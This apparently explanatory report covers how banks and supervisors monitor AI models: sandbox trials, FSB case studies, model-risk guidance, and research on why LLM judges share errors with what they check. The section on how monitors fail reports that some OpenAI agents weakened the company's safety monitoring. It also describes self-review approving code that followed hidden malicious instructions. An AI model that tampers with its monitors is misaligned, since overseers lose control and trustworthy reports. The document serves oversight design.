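| Risk-analysis agent | 95% less time per query, with full accuracy | Productivity and the agent's own accuracy |
| Identity checks for new customers | Onboarding about 40% shorter | Productivity |
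| Wealth-management chatbots | Above 99 out of 100 for accuracy and relevance | The chatbots' own quality |
| Ping An Digital Bank's check of customers' selfies | Detection accuracy above 96% | Fraud detection |
| HSBC's deepfake detector | None of about 20 attempts succeeded | Fraud detection |
| Standard Chartered's client summaries | About one minute instead of several hours | Productivity |

A deepfake detector is itself a base model, since it examines a picture of a customer. The bank still needs a way to know when the detector has stopped working, for instance because criminals have switched to a new image generator.

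The fraud figures are also hard to interpret. If 4% of the selfies in Ping An's test were fake, a system that accepted every selfie would have been 96% accurate. HSBC's result is encouraging, but it comes from only 20 attempts. A detector that let through one deepfake in seven would still have about a 5% chance of stopping 20 in a row. Biometric Update similarly complains that the lack of public detail on testing methods makes it hard to compare the systems or predict how they would perform outside the sandbox.

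The chatbots' scores are indirectly relevant to monitoring because they can indicate how many wrong replies a monitor has to catch. If a score of 99 means 1% of replies are wrong, a bank that sends 50,000 replies a month still sends 500 wrong ones. If it means nearly every reply is right but could be slightly more relevant, a judge may have almost nothing to catch, and most of the replies it stops will be correct.

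### The successor programme

The next round of trials comes closer to testing AI oversight directly. The HKMA's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++*, issued in August 2026 with the regulators of securities, insurance and pensions, lists 36 use cases involving 30 financial institutions and 27 technology partners, selected from nearly 100 proposals. The trials focus on agents that carry out whole processes, such as onboarding customers, making payments and handling insurance claims. They will also examine how AI can provide "dynamic oversight" of the actions that other AI applications take.

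Checking a payment agent is harder than checking text, because the check has to work before the money is sent. Technical trials were due to start later in 2026.

In one Hang Seng Bank pilot, an "AI reviewer" will check a retail chatbot's draft replies before customers receive them, to make them more accurate, better in tone and more compliant with the rules, according to the newspaper 信報財經新聞 in *恒生兩個用例入選金管局GenA.I.沙盒++*. A second pilot will use generative AI to verify the documents of new business customers, look for early warning signs and write a summary of each investigation, but a person will make the final decision.

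Hang Seng's earlier sandbox project automated parts of fraud investigations using invented cases, and more than 90% of the data it extracted matched the reference answers. The new pilots will also use public or synthetic data. This protects customers' privacy, but a reviewer that does well on tidy invented questions may do worse with real customers, who ask about two things at once, leave out dates and get product names wrong. The bank would need a further test before relying on it.

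### Case studies from the Financial Stability Board

In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a consultation report titled *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The report includes case studies of anonymous institutions. Those in its overview of how firms use AI are about credit, fraud and productivity. Three of them are close enough to monitoring to be worth examining.

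A large regional bank uses machine learning to watch its small-business loans for signs that a borrower is running short of cash. In 2022 the system identified more than 95% of the loans that later went bad, at least three months before the businesses had trouble repaying. The bank then contacted the borrowers the system had identified, and more than 80% of them avoided default.

This is an early-warning system for borrowers, but it could also help a bank monitor its credit model, since a jump in warnings about recently approved loans would suggest that the model had underestimated their risk. The figures are hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, however. Suppose the bank had 10,000 such loans, 300 defaulted and the system flagged 285 of those. If it flagged 1,500 loans in total, 1,215 of them, or 81%, did not default. Many or even all of those 1,215 borrowers might have avoided default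 without any help from the bank.

In the fraud case, an AI system updates other detection tools. A large international bank already monitored more than 80 million signals a day from payments and online banking. It built an agent that looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to catch them. Fraud analysts approve every rule before the bank uses it. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by more than 20% between the first half of the 2025 financial year and the first half of 2026.

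Such an agent can help a bank's fixed rules keep up with new kinds of fraud. It is unclear how much of the fall in losses came from the agent, because the bank also sent its customers thousands of fraud warnings a day in the same period, and criminals may have moved to easier targets. The bank could measure the agent's contribution by running the old rules in the background on the same payments and counting the frauds that only the new rules caught.

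The third case shows why a human check may be less independent than it seems. A medium-sized bank's assistant extracts figures from small businesses' accounts and drafts the case for a loan. It was just over 80% accurate at extracting financial data, and it cut the time for a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. At 80% accuracy, four figures in a file of 20 would be wrong. A loan officer who reads only the draft will probably miss them, and checking the original accounts takes up some of the time saved.

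On the other hand, the assistant did as well as manual reviewers at finding inconsistent data and possible signs of fraud in every test case. Of the three examples, only this one includes a comparison with the bank's previous method on the same task and cases. The report doesn't give the number of test cases.

### JPMorgan's patent application

JPMorgan Chase has applied for a patent on a system that would monitor many models at once. Checking each one is "difficult, time consuming and daunting" for a company with hundreds of them, the bank wrote, in a passage quoted in The Daily Upside's *JPMorgan Patent Could Add Guardrails to AI in Banking*. The method works roughly as follows:

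1. Record a model's outputs over a period such as a week. These could be fraud scores, approvals and refusals, or the number of money transfers.
2. Compare them with the outputs from an earlier period of the same kind.
3. If the difference is too large, work out which parts of the business it affects and look for the root cause.
4. Notify a person who can fix it.

Suppose a fraud model checks seven million payments a week and normally declines 2% of them, or 140,000. This week it declines 2.6%, or 182,000, a 30% rise that exceeds the bank's alarm threshold of 10%. At an average of €50 each, the extra 42,000 declined payments total €2.1 million. The monitoring system might then find that the increase began on Tuesday afternoon, when engineers installed a new version of the model.

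The comparison is a statistical test and needs no second learned model. The link to business impact and root cause is more unusual, and the review by Naveed and colleagues found this link weak in existing monitors. The €2.1 million figure gives the person on duty a better reason to act than a drift score would.

Comparing each week with the one before can miss slow changes. If the share of declined payments grows by 2% every week, the weekly change stays well below the 10% trigger, but after a year the model declines 5.6% of payments instead of 2%. A sudden fault can also go unnoticed after the first week, because the system is then comparing one faulty week with another. A bank can avoid both problems by also comparing each week with fixed reference data.

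JPMorgan has hundreds of models and considered this system worth the cost of a patent application, which suggests that monitoring them is a problem for the bank. The application does not prove that JPMorgan runs the system, or that the system would work. Companies apply for patents on many ideas they never use, partly to stop competitors from using them.

### What the surveys count

Surveys show that the number of AI systems that need monitoring is growing fast. In Hong Kong, 75% of banks surveyed by the HKMA had built AI into their operations by 2025, up from 59% in 2022. A later study by the Hong Kong Institute for Monetary and Financial Research covers the wider financial sector, using a survey and interviews from January to July 2026. *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc* (Zhou, 2026) reports that 90% of institutions use generative AI or plan to, up from 75% in 2025. Only 13% already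 use AI agents, but another 56% plan to.

If those plans go ahead, the number of institutions with agents will rise about fivefold. Most of them will have to choose how to monitor their agents before there is much evidence from live use. Banks seem more careful where mistakes matter most. The FSB found that they were generally quick to adopt AI in operations and risk management, but more cautious about using it for core financial decisions in customer-facing work.

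These figures all measure AI adoption, not whether or how well firms monitor their AI. The Bank of England's 2020 survey on the pandemic is more relevant to monitoring, but its answers depended on how well each bank could notice harm to its models.

A bank that calculates a PSI once a quarter can say it monitors its models, and so can one that checks every chatbot reply before sending it. Asking what share of its models a bank monitors, by what method, and who found the last ten serious faults would therefore be more informative than asking only whether it monitors them. If the monitor found eight of those faults and customers found two, the monitor is probably useful, but if customers found eight, the bank has a problem that a yes would have hidden.

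### The missing figures

None of the bank trials, case studies or patent accounts above gives a detection rate for a monitor on a live base model. Banks have understandable reasons to withhold such figures, since criminals could use a list of the faults a fraud monitor misses, and anyone suing the bank could use a record of chatbot errors. Both reasons are weaker for test results on invented cases, which the sandbox banks could publish at little risk.

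Missed failures are the hardest to count, because the monitor's own records contain only the failures it detected. A bank has to find the others through complaints, later outcomes or a random sample that people check by hand. Suppose a monitor flagged 40 wrong replies in a month, and staff checked 1,000 of the 49,000 replies it had passed and found five more errors. At that rate, the monitor missed about 245 errors and caught only about 14% of the total, which the count of flagged replies alone would not show.

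Comparisons with simpler checks are also missing. For example, if Hang Seng's reviewer caught 90 of 100 errors planted in draft replies and a set of fixed rules caught 85 of the 100, the reviewer would catch between 5 and 15 errors that the rules missed, depending on how much the two overlap. If the rules caught only 20, the reviewer would add at least 70. The bank would also have to count the correct replies that each method stopped. The HKMA could make such comparisons easier by giving every participating bank the same set of faulty replies and publishing the range of results without naming the banks.

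## What do bank supervisors expect?

Supervisors expect banks to keep checking their AI after launch, and to check it more closely where a mistake would do more harm. Most let banks choose the methods and thresholds. In the United States, even the general expectations are voluntary, and separate documents cover traditional models and generative AI.

### US guidance on traditional models

Until April 2026, US banks worked from guidance on model risk that two federal agencies issued in 2011. The agencies then replaced it with the guidance mentioned earlier, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same text in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

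SR 26-2 describes ongoing monitoring as evaluating whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. This covers both of the credit model's problems, since younger applicants are a change in clients and higher interest rates are a change in market conditions. A model that no longer performs as expected may need to be redeveloped, adjusted or given an overlay, which is a correction applied to its output, such as doubling every predicted risk in the recession example.

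The guidance also describes outcomes analysis, in which the bank compares the model's outputs with what happened and looks for persistent deviations beyond the bank's performance thresholds. The guidance doesn't prescribe the PSI or any other measure. Because of the label delay, a lender can't complete this analysis for a month's loans until a year later.

A bank that buys its credit model from a vendor may never receive the code or development data, but the Federal Reserve still considers it sound practice for the bank to monitor the model and analyse its outcomes. A blackbox metamodel would suit this case because it needs only the base model's outputs. Monitoring can also partly make up for a late validation. A bank that urgently needs a new fraud model may start using it before validation is complete, but should then consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

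How much of this a bank does depends on the model's materiality, which combines exposure (how much the output affects business decisions) with purpose. The credit model, which handles 10,000 applications a month, is clearly material. For an immaterial model, such as one that forecasts how many umbrellas to order for a marketing event, the bank could simply list the model, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it more material.

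Failing to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but the agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. An examiner could not fault a bank merely for having no drift tests, but might have grounds to step in if the bank kept lending for a year on badly underestimated risks. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

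### Is a monitor itself a "model"?

If a metamodel counts as a model, the bank has a reason to list, validate and monitor it like any other model. SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method, system or approach that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance altogether because they are new and changing fast.

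The guidance doesn't discuss tools that monitor other models, so a bank has to apply the general definition. The table shows one reading of it, and an examiner might interpret the definition differently.

| Monitor | Apparent status under SR 26-2 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that blocks refunds above €15 | Not a model | Fixed rule with no statistical theory |
| PSI with the usual cut-offs | Probably not a model | Simple arithmetic, although the index has a statistical basis |
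| Domain classifier or isolation forest | Model | Statistical method that produces a score |
| Metamodel that estimates accuracy | Model | Statistical method that produces an estimate |
| Small classifier that checks chatbot replies | Model | AI, but not generative |
| LLM judge | Outside the guidance | Generative AI |

Some monitors are hard to classify. The lookup-table metamodel described earlier needs only multiplication and addition, but it relies on the statistical assumption that old hit rates still apply. A typed decision model starts as an LLM and is then trained to return probabilities instead of text, so a bank could argue that it is generative or that it isn't.

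Under this reading, a small classifier would come under the guidance but an LLM judge would not, even if both checked the same chatbot reply for the same wrong fee. That is odd, because the LLM judge is harder to predict. Still, a bank wouldn't gain much by choosing the judge to avoid the guidance, which is voluntary. According to the footnote, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools that the guidance leaves out.

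Treating metamodels as models doesn't have to double the review work. Suppose a bank has 200 models, each with its own metamodel, and a full review takes one week per model per year. Reviewing every metamodel in full would take another 200 weeks a year, the work of four to five people. If only 20 of the metamodels can delay an application, the bank might review those in full and spend half a day on each of the others. The metamodel reviews would then take 38 weeks, less than one person's working year.

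However, a metamodel that only writes reports can still be material. In the recession example, the monitor went on reporting 91% accuracy while the true figure was 82%. If the head of lending keeps lending because of that report, the metamodel affects every loan the bank makes. A bank should therefore judge a metamodel's exposure by the decisions that depend on it, not by whether it can block anything.

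SR 26-2 also asks banks to consider risk in aggregate, including models that rely on the same data or assumptions. For example, a credit model and a metamodel might both have been trained on pre-recession loans. The bank could link the two in its inventory so that whoever reviews one also sees what it shares with the other.

### The OCC's framework for generative AI and agents

The April guidance left banks without specific federal direction on model risk for chatbots and agents. The OCC partly addressed this on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence under an executive order, so the framework covers ordinary customer-service chatbots as well as more powerful systems. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) describes it as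 the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator.

The framework has 16 components, including performance monitoring, testing and independent challenge. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however advanced the technology is. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting (OCC, 2026).

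Examiners can sort each use of AI into one of four tiers. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors to consider:

- the consequences of the decision
- whether the bank can reverse it
- the effect on customers or finances
- the system's autonomy
- the sensitivity of its data
- how well the bank can explain its output
- where the system came from, such as an outside vendor

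Tier 4, the lowest, covers uses that people control and that expose no customer or financial data, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). Tier 1 covers systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in Tier 1, and AI-assisted underwriting and messages that an agent sends to customers in Tier 2. The OCC does not require a scoring formula or set a fixed list of controls for each tier.

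An LLM judge would need a tier too, and the right one seems to depend on which other checks the bank has dropped because of it. Suppose a judge grades chatbot replies for a monthly report while employees still approve every refund. If the judge makes a mistake, the employees may catch it. If the bank then lets the chatbot pay refunds whenever the judge approves, a mistaken approval sends money out. The second use probably belongs in a higher tier, even though the judge's software is the same.

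The framework explicitly accepts some use of AI to check AI. National Law Review's summary lists LLM judges, adversarial tests and red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) as ways to test whether controls still work. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* (2026) reports that the OCC's risk report in May had already described AI in general as a way for banks to support their risk management and monitoring.

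#### What an examiner might ask about the overdraft agent

An examiner could apply the framework to the overdraft agent from earlier, beginning with its written purpose. Mayer Brown notes that the OCC suggests stating limits in terms that someone can test. An examiner could test whether the agent stays within "may refund one fee of up to €15 per customer per year", but "helps customers with fees" is too vague to test.

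Under the framework, a bank may treat an action outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. If the agent refunds a late-payment fee that the bank would have refunded anyway, the monitor should still report it. A judge that assesses only fairness to customers would miss this, so the monitor also needs the list of permitted actions.

A bank may also fail to notice that the agent is running but doing the wrong thing, because its response times can look normal while it pays the same refund thousands of times. The framework suggests rate limits, circuit breakers and kill switches for such cases. The earlier rule that pauses the agent at 200 refunds a day is a circuit breaker.

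The examiner may also ask how the bank knows that last spring's tests still apply. Steptoe notes the framework's concern that validating a system once may not be enough, because the system can give different outputs for the same input or change when a vendor updates it. The monitor may have the same problem. One company's monitoring product may run on an LLM from another company, with which the bank has no contract. National Law Review points out that the bank remains accountable for such arrangements.

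If people approve the agent's larger refunds, they need the information, time and authority to refuse them. An employee who has to approve 500 refunds an hour has about seven seconds for each. The framework warns that approvals in such volumes can undermine oversight.

Finally, the bank needs a way to repair the damage. The OCC names false statements about fees, rates and account status as a compliance risk, which would include the draft reply that promised a €45 refund. Legal 500 reports that after such a failure, a bank may identify everyone affected, assess each person's harm and independently verify that it has put things right. If the judge missed this error for a week, the bank would have to search about 12,000 replies, which it couldn't do without a full log.

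### The UK, the EU and Asia

UK supervisors issued principles for model risk three years before the US revised its own. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out five principles in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23 and in effect since May 2024. The software vendor CIMCON summarises the two most relevant to monitoring. Under Principle 4, banks should have an independent validation process that includes monitoring performance. Under Principle 5, they should restrict models that may be underperforming, where appropriate, and have a process for alerting the right people.

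According to the PRA, SS1/23 applies only to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. It does not cover a smaller lender that uses standard formulas for capital, even if an AI model makes all of that lender's loan decisions.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which is responsible for consumer protection in the UK, published *AI in financial services*, a collection of good and poor practice, in October 2026. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* reports that some firms added governance only after deployment or failed to adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. A bank would make the second mistake if it let a question-answering chatbot pay refunds but kept a judge that checks only the chatbot's replies.

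The FCA also wants agents to have "continuous, conditional assurance", which presumably means that approval lasts only while the checks stay satisfactory. Firms' incident reports must cover near-misses as well as significant AI failures. These reports could eventually supply some of the figures that banks don't publish, since a bad reply that the judge stopped before it reached a customer might count as a near-miss. The FCA is building its own AI to help oversee firms, including an agent that will help supervise about 9,000 small firms that report market transactions.

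Unlike the others, the EU makes monitoring a legal duty. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime. Deployers must monitor the systems in use, following the provider's instructions. A bank can meet the deployer's duty by complying with the internal-governance rules in EU financial services law, so the Act may add less for banks than for other companies. These duties will not apply to credit scoring until December 2027.

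Hong Kong's supervisor issued new guidance in October alongside its sandbox results, and plans to consult on a framework for governing AI agents. The FSB, the international body behind the case studies in the previous section, finds that authorities such as those in Singapore, Japan, Switzerland and Canada take a common approach. They support AI adoption but stress strong governance, clear accountability and sound risk management, especially for the riskiest uses.

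### The FSB's 12 practices

The FSB's report is the closest to a shared international position. It sets out 12 sound practices for all kinds of financial institution. Four cover governance across the organisation, and six cover managing each use of AI throughout its life, starting with an assessment of its importance and risks. The last two cover cyber risk and outside suppliers. The ninth practice is to evaluate performance through assessment, testing and ongoing monitoring, in proportion to the importance and risk of each use. The eleventh includes using AI tools to manage cyber risk where appropriate. In its June draft, the FSB presented the practices as a menu, not an international standard.

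The final version appeared on 15 October with stronger advice on agents. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that the intensity of oversight should also depend on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is. For the overdraft agent, the triggers might be a refund above €15, a second request within a year or a customer reporting financial distress.

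The FSB also dropped a recommendation to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees". The new text warns that agents don't reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. For example, an agent told to reduce complaints about fees might refund every fee. A manager used to supervising people might look for carelessness or dishonesty, but neither would explain the refunds. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a warning that an agent's abilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A bank should therefore retest the monitor whenever it gives the agent a new tool, even if the LLM is the same.

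Officials differ on how important human approval is. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May, executives at the Bank of England and the FSB suggested that keeping overall accountability was more important than keeping a human in the loop. Their view can be reconciled with the October text. Nobody could usefully approve all 50,000 of a chatbot's monthly replies, but a person could approve the 100 riskiest refunds, while a named executive is accountable for everything else.

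### Flexible principles or guesswork?

Industry bodies mostly welcome the FSB's light-touch approach. The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large financial firms, asked the FSB to keep its practices principles-based, proportionate and technology-neutral. It was particularly concerned that authorities might turn the practices and case studies into prescriptive rules (GFMA, 2026). This concern is reasonable because Skadden, in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), expects the practices to influence supervisors even though they are voluntary.

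The history of the PSI supports the case for flexibility. Potgieter and colleagues found that small portfolios can cross the 0.25 threshold by chance, so if a supervisor had required banks to rebuild any model above it, some rebuilds could have been unnecessary. A large lender could also have stayed well below the threshold while its losses grew. A fixed threshold for LLM judges would probably become outdated even sooner, because the judges improved so much between GPT-3.5 Turbo and the models of 2026.

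Critics reply that banks still have to make these decisions, but without help. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, argues that the April guidance left bankers to resolve many concerns about AI, especially agents, themselves. It cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That figure is weak evidence about banks, since hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021 and almost any later number would look like a huge increase. Another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, makes the stronger point that the exclusion doesn't relieve banks of their obligation to deal with the risks.

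The OCC's framework answers some of this criticism. But it applies only to banks that the OCC supervises, so state-chartered banks have to rely on their own regulators for guidance. State supervisors issued a separate framework for their examiners in September. The OCC's framework is also permissive, listing many things that a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Banks are not expected to assess themselves against it, but Jones Day expects that examiners may refer to it in upcoming examinations. A cautious bank will probably treat it as a checklist anyway, and so take on the work of complying with a rule without the certainty that a rule would provide.

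Supervisors' expectations are least clear on how good a monitor has to be. If one bank tests its LLM judge every month on 200 planted errors, and another tests its judge once a year on 20, both can say that their monitoring is proportionate to the risk. If the second bank's judge catches 15 of the 20, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%, and SR 26-2 gives no figure for deciding whether this is acceptable.

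Supervisors could reduce the guesswork by asking each bank to set its own thresholds before launch and to report how many planted faults its monitor caught and how many false alarms it raised. Banks would still choose their methods, and examiners could compare results across banks. The US agencies could raise this when they request information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems, which the OCC said in April they planned to do.

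## Who checks the monitor?

A monitor is useful only if it tends to be right when the base model is wrong. Suppose a chatbot sends 50,000 replies a month and 2,500 of them (5%) are wrong. A monitor that misses 10% of those errors lets 250 through, or 0.5% of all replies. A monitor that tends to make the same mistakes as the chatbot might miss 60% and let 1,500 through, or 3% of all replies. A vendor's test may not reveal the difference, because both monitors could catch 90% of the errors that the vendor made up for the test.

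### How monitors fail

Monitors go out of date for the same reasons as base models. A metamodel trained on old loans can be wrong about new ones, and the company that provides an LLM judge can change it without warning. A monitor can also get worse because the model it checks has changed. If the bank upgrades its chatbot, the new version may make fewer but subtler errors, and the old judge may miss a larger share of them.

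Monitors also tend to reflect past failures, so they get better at catching errors the bank already knows about. If customers complained about wrong fees last year, the judge's rubric may now have three criteria about fees and none about the savings account that the bank launched last month.

A monitor that relies on the same information as the base model can repeat its mistakes. Suppose the bank cuts a refund from €25 to €15, but nobody updates the policy document. The chatbot promises €25, and the judge approves the reply because it checks it against the same document. Withholding the document from the judge wouldn't help. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gives an example in which a judge flagged a faulty answer only when it also received the three source passages. Someone therefore has to keep the document current.

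Staff may check less carefully because a monitor exists. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 refunds a month, 50 of them wrong, and the employees who approve them catch 70% of the errors, so 15 get through. The bank then adds a monitor that catches half of the errors before the employees look. If the employees stay as careful as before, seven or eight errors get through. If they start to trust the monitor and catch only 30% of the errors that reach them, 17 or 18 get through, which is more than without the monitor. *Response to Consultation*, which the technology company Certavixx Technologies submitted to the FSB, warns of human oversight that formally exists but has become routine approval. The FSB's June draft suggests investigating cases where people consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes.

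An agent may also interfere with its monitor. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. A bank's agent should therefore have no permission to change its monitor's settings, thresholds or logs.

### Language models often make the same mistakes

The difference between the two monitors in the opening example comes down to how strongly their errors are correlated with the chatbot's. Let p be the share of replies that the chatbot gets wrong, q the share that the monitor misjudges (including false alarms), and ρ the correlation between the two kinds of error. The share of replies on which both are wrong is

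pq + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

With p = 5% and q = 10%, this gives 0.5% if the errors are unrelated and 3% if their correlation is 0.38. The monitor misjudges the same number of replies in both cases, but more of its mistakes fall on wrong replies when the correlation is higher.

Correlations of this size are common among LLMs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design made more similar errors. But accurate models also made similar errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

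Models from different companies can make nearly identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A bank that bought its chatbot from one company and its judge from the other would have had almost no protection on those questions.

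This kind of overlap distorts a judge's grades. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a relative of Cohen's kappa that allows for the models' accuracies and counts different wrong answers as disagreement. Take two models that each get 90% of four-option questions right. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree about 81.3% of the time. If they agree 90% of the time, their similarity is

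(0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813) = 0.46

where 0 means no more agreement than chance. The full version also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option.

The team had nine judges, working without an answer key, mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Better models also tend to resemble good judges, but after the team controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

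Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models and found that errors became more alike as models became more accurate, even when the models came from different developers. This is awkward for banks, which are most likely to rely on an AI judge when a chatbot is good and its errors are harder for people to notice. The study can't show that similarity causes the higher marks, and it measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

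### How many opinions a panel is worth

A bank might hope to avoid shared errors by asking several judges and taking a vote. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the panel contains about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine LLMs from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences, asking whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

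All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel scored 72.0% overall, compared with 71.8% for its best member, and on two other datasets the best member beat the panel. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

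Some of the overlap may come from the questions. People often disagreed about the answers, so nine judges who differ from the majority are not necessarily all wrong. Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only a small part of the gap, but questions about a bank's fees usually have clearer answers.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used newer models and a different task, which was choosing the better of two answers. The table combines its results with Kohli's.

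| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine LLMs from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small open ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

GPT, Claude and Grok were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges each err in 8% of cases, they would both err in 0.64% of cases if their errors were independent, and in 4.9% at 7.7 times that rate. One judge would then miss about 60% of the other's errors, as in the opening example.

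Rewording the prompt or retraining the same model from a different random starting point did little to make the judges more independent. Mixing large and small models worked better, since their errors had a correlation of only 0.07. However, a small model is usually a worse judge. The mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time on one dataset, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok, but on a harder dataset it scored 71.3% and they scored 68.0%.

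Using a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared typed decision models with ordinary LLM judges. The LLM judges repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even with extra reasoning, so sending them the decision model's doubtful cases improved accuracy little. Banks that run cheap checks first and expensive ones second may have the same problem.

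None of these experiments tested a bank's chatbot together with its monitor. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) advises measuring shared errors on the answers a system actually produces, rather than assuming that models with different names or providers make unrelated errors. A bank could have experts grade 1,000 replies and count how often the chatbot and the monitor are both wrong. If the chatbot gets 50 wrong and the monitor misjudges 100, about five errors should overlap by chance. If 30 overlap, the bank needs a different monitor.

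### A model that checks its own work

Some banks may be tempted to have an agent review its own actions, because this needs no second system. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested self-review in ten models by having each rate the same action both in a new conversation, where the action appeared in the user's message, and in a conversation where it appeared as the model's own earlier output.

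The models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own. In a coding test, the model separated working code from faulty code almost perfectly when it rated the code in a new conversation (AUC 0.99), but less well when it wrote and rated the code in the same reply (AUC 0.89). In another test, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed a hidden malicious instruction. More reasoning did not reliably help.

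Telling a model that it had written something had little effect, so the problem comes mostly from how the conversation is structured. A bank can reduce the problem at almost no cost by sending each proposed refund to the judge in a new conversation. If the judge and the agent use the same model, the judge may still lack the same knowledge that the agent lacks.

The bias was strongest for actions that the model had just produced, and much weaker or absent for examples written by others. Khullar and colleagues point out that a test on a fixed set of examples can therefore make a monitor look better than it will be in use.

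### Does every monitor need another monitor?

A bank that doesn't trust its chatbot without a monitor seems to have no reason to trust the monitor without a second one, which would need a third, and so on. In *Who watches the AI watchers?*, Brodsky quotes IBM researcher Kush Varshney, who called "validating validators" a big problem and an open research question.

An endless chain of monitors seems unnecessary if the monitors are independent. The table assumes that each one misses 10% of the errors that reach it. It shows how many of the chatbot's 2,500 errors get through, and how many would if 1,000 of them were of a kind that no LLM in the chain can detect.

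| Monitors in the chain | Independent errors | 1,000 errors that no monitor detects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 1 | 250 | 1,150 |
| 2 | 25 | 1,015 |
| 3 | 2 or 3 | 1,002 |

A bank with independent monitors can stop after two or three, because the remaining errors cost less than another monitor. It should stop after one or two if the monitors share blind spots, because adding more of the same kind achieves almost nothing. The regress argument shows that adding models doesn't settle whether the last one works, but it doesn't rule out other ways to settle it.

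A bank also doesn't need a second monitor constantly checking the first. It can test the monitor on a few hundred cases with known answers to estimate how many errors it misses. The chain of checks then ends with whatever supplied those answers.

A bank can check a credit model's monitor against loan outcomes, since a borrower either repays or defaults, whatever the model and its monitor predicted. But these outcomes arrive late and are incomplete, and a chatbot's wrong answer may leave no outcome to check against.

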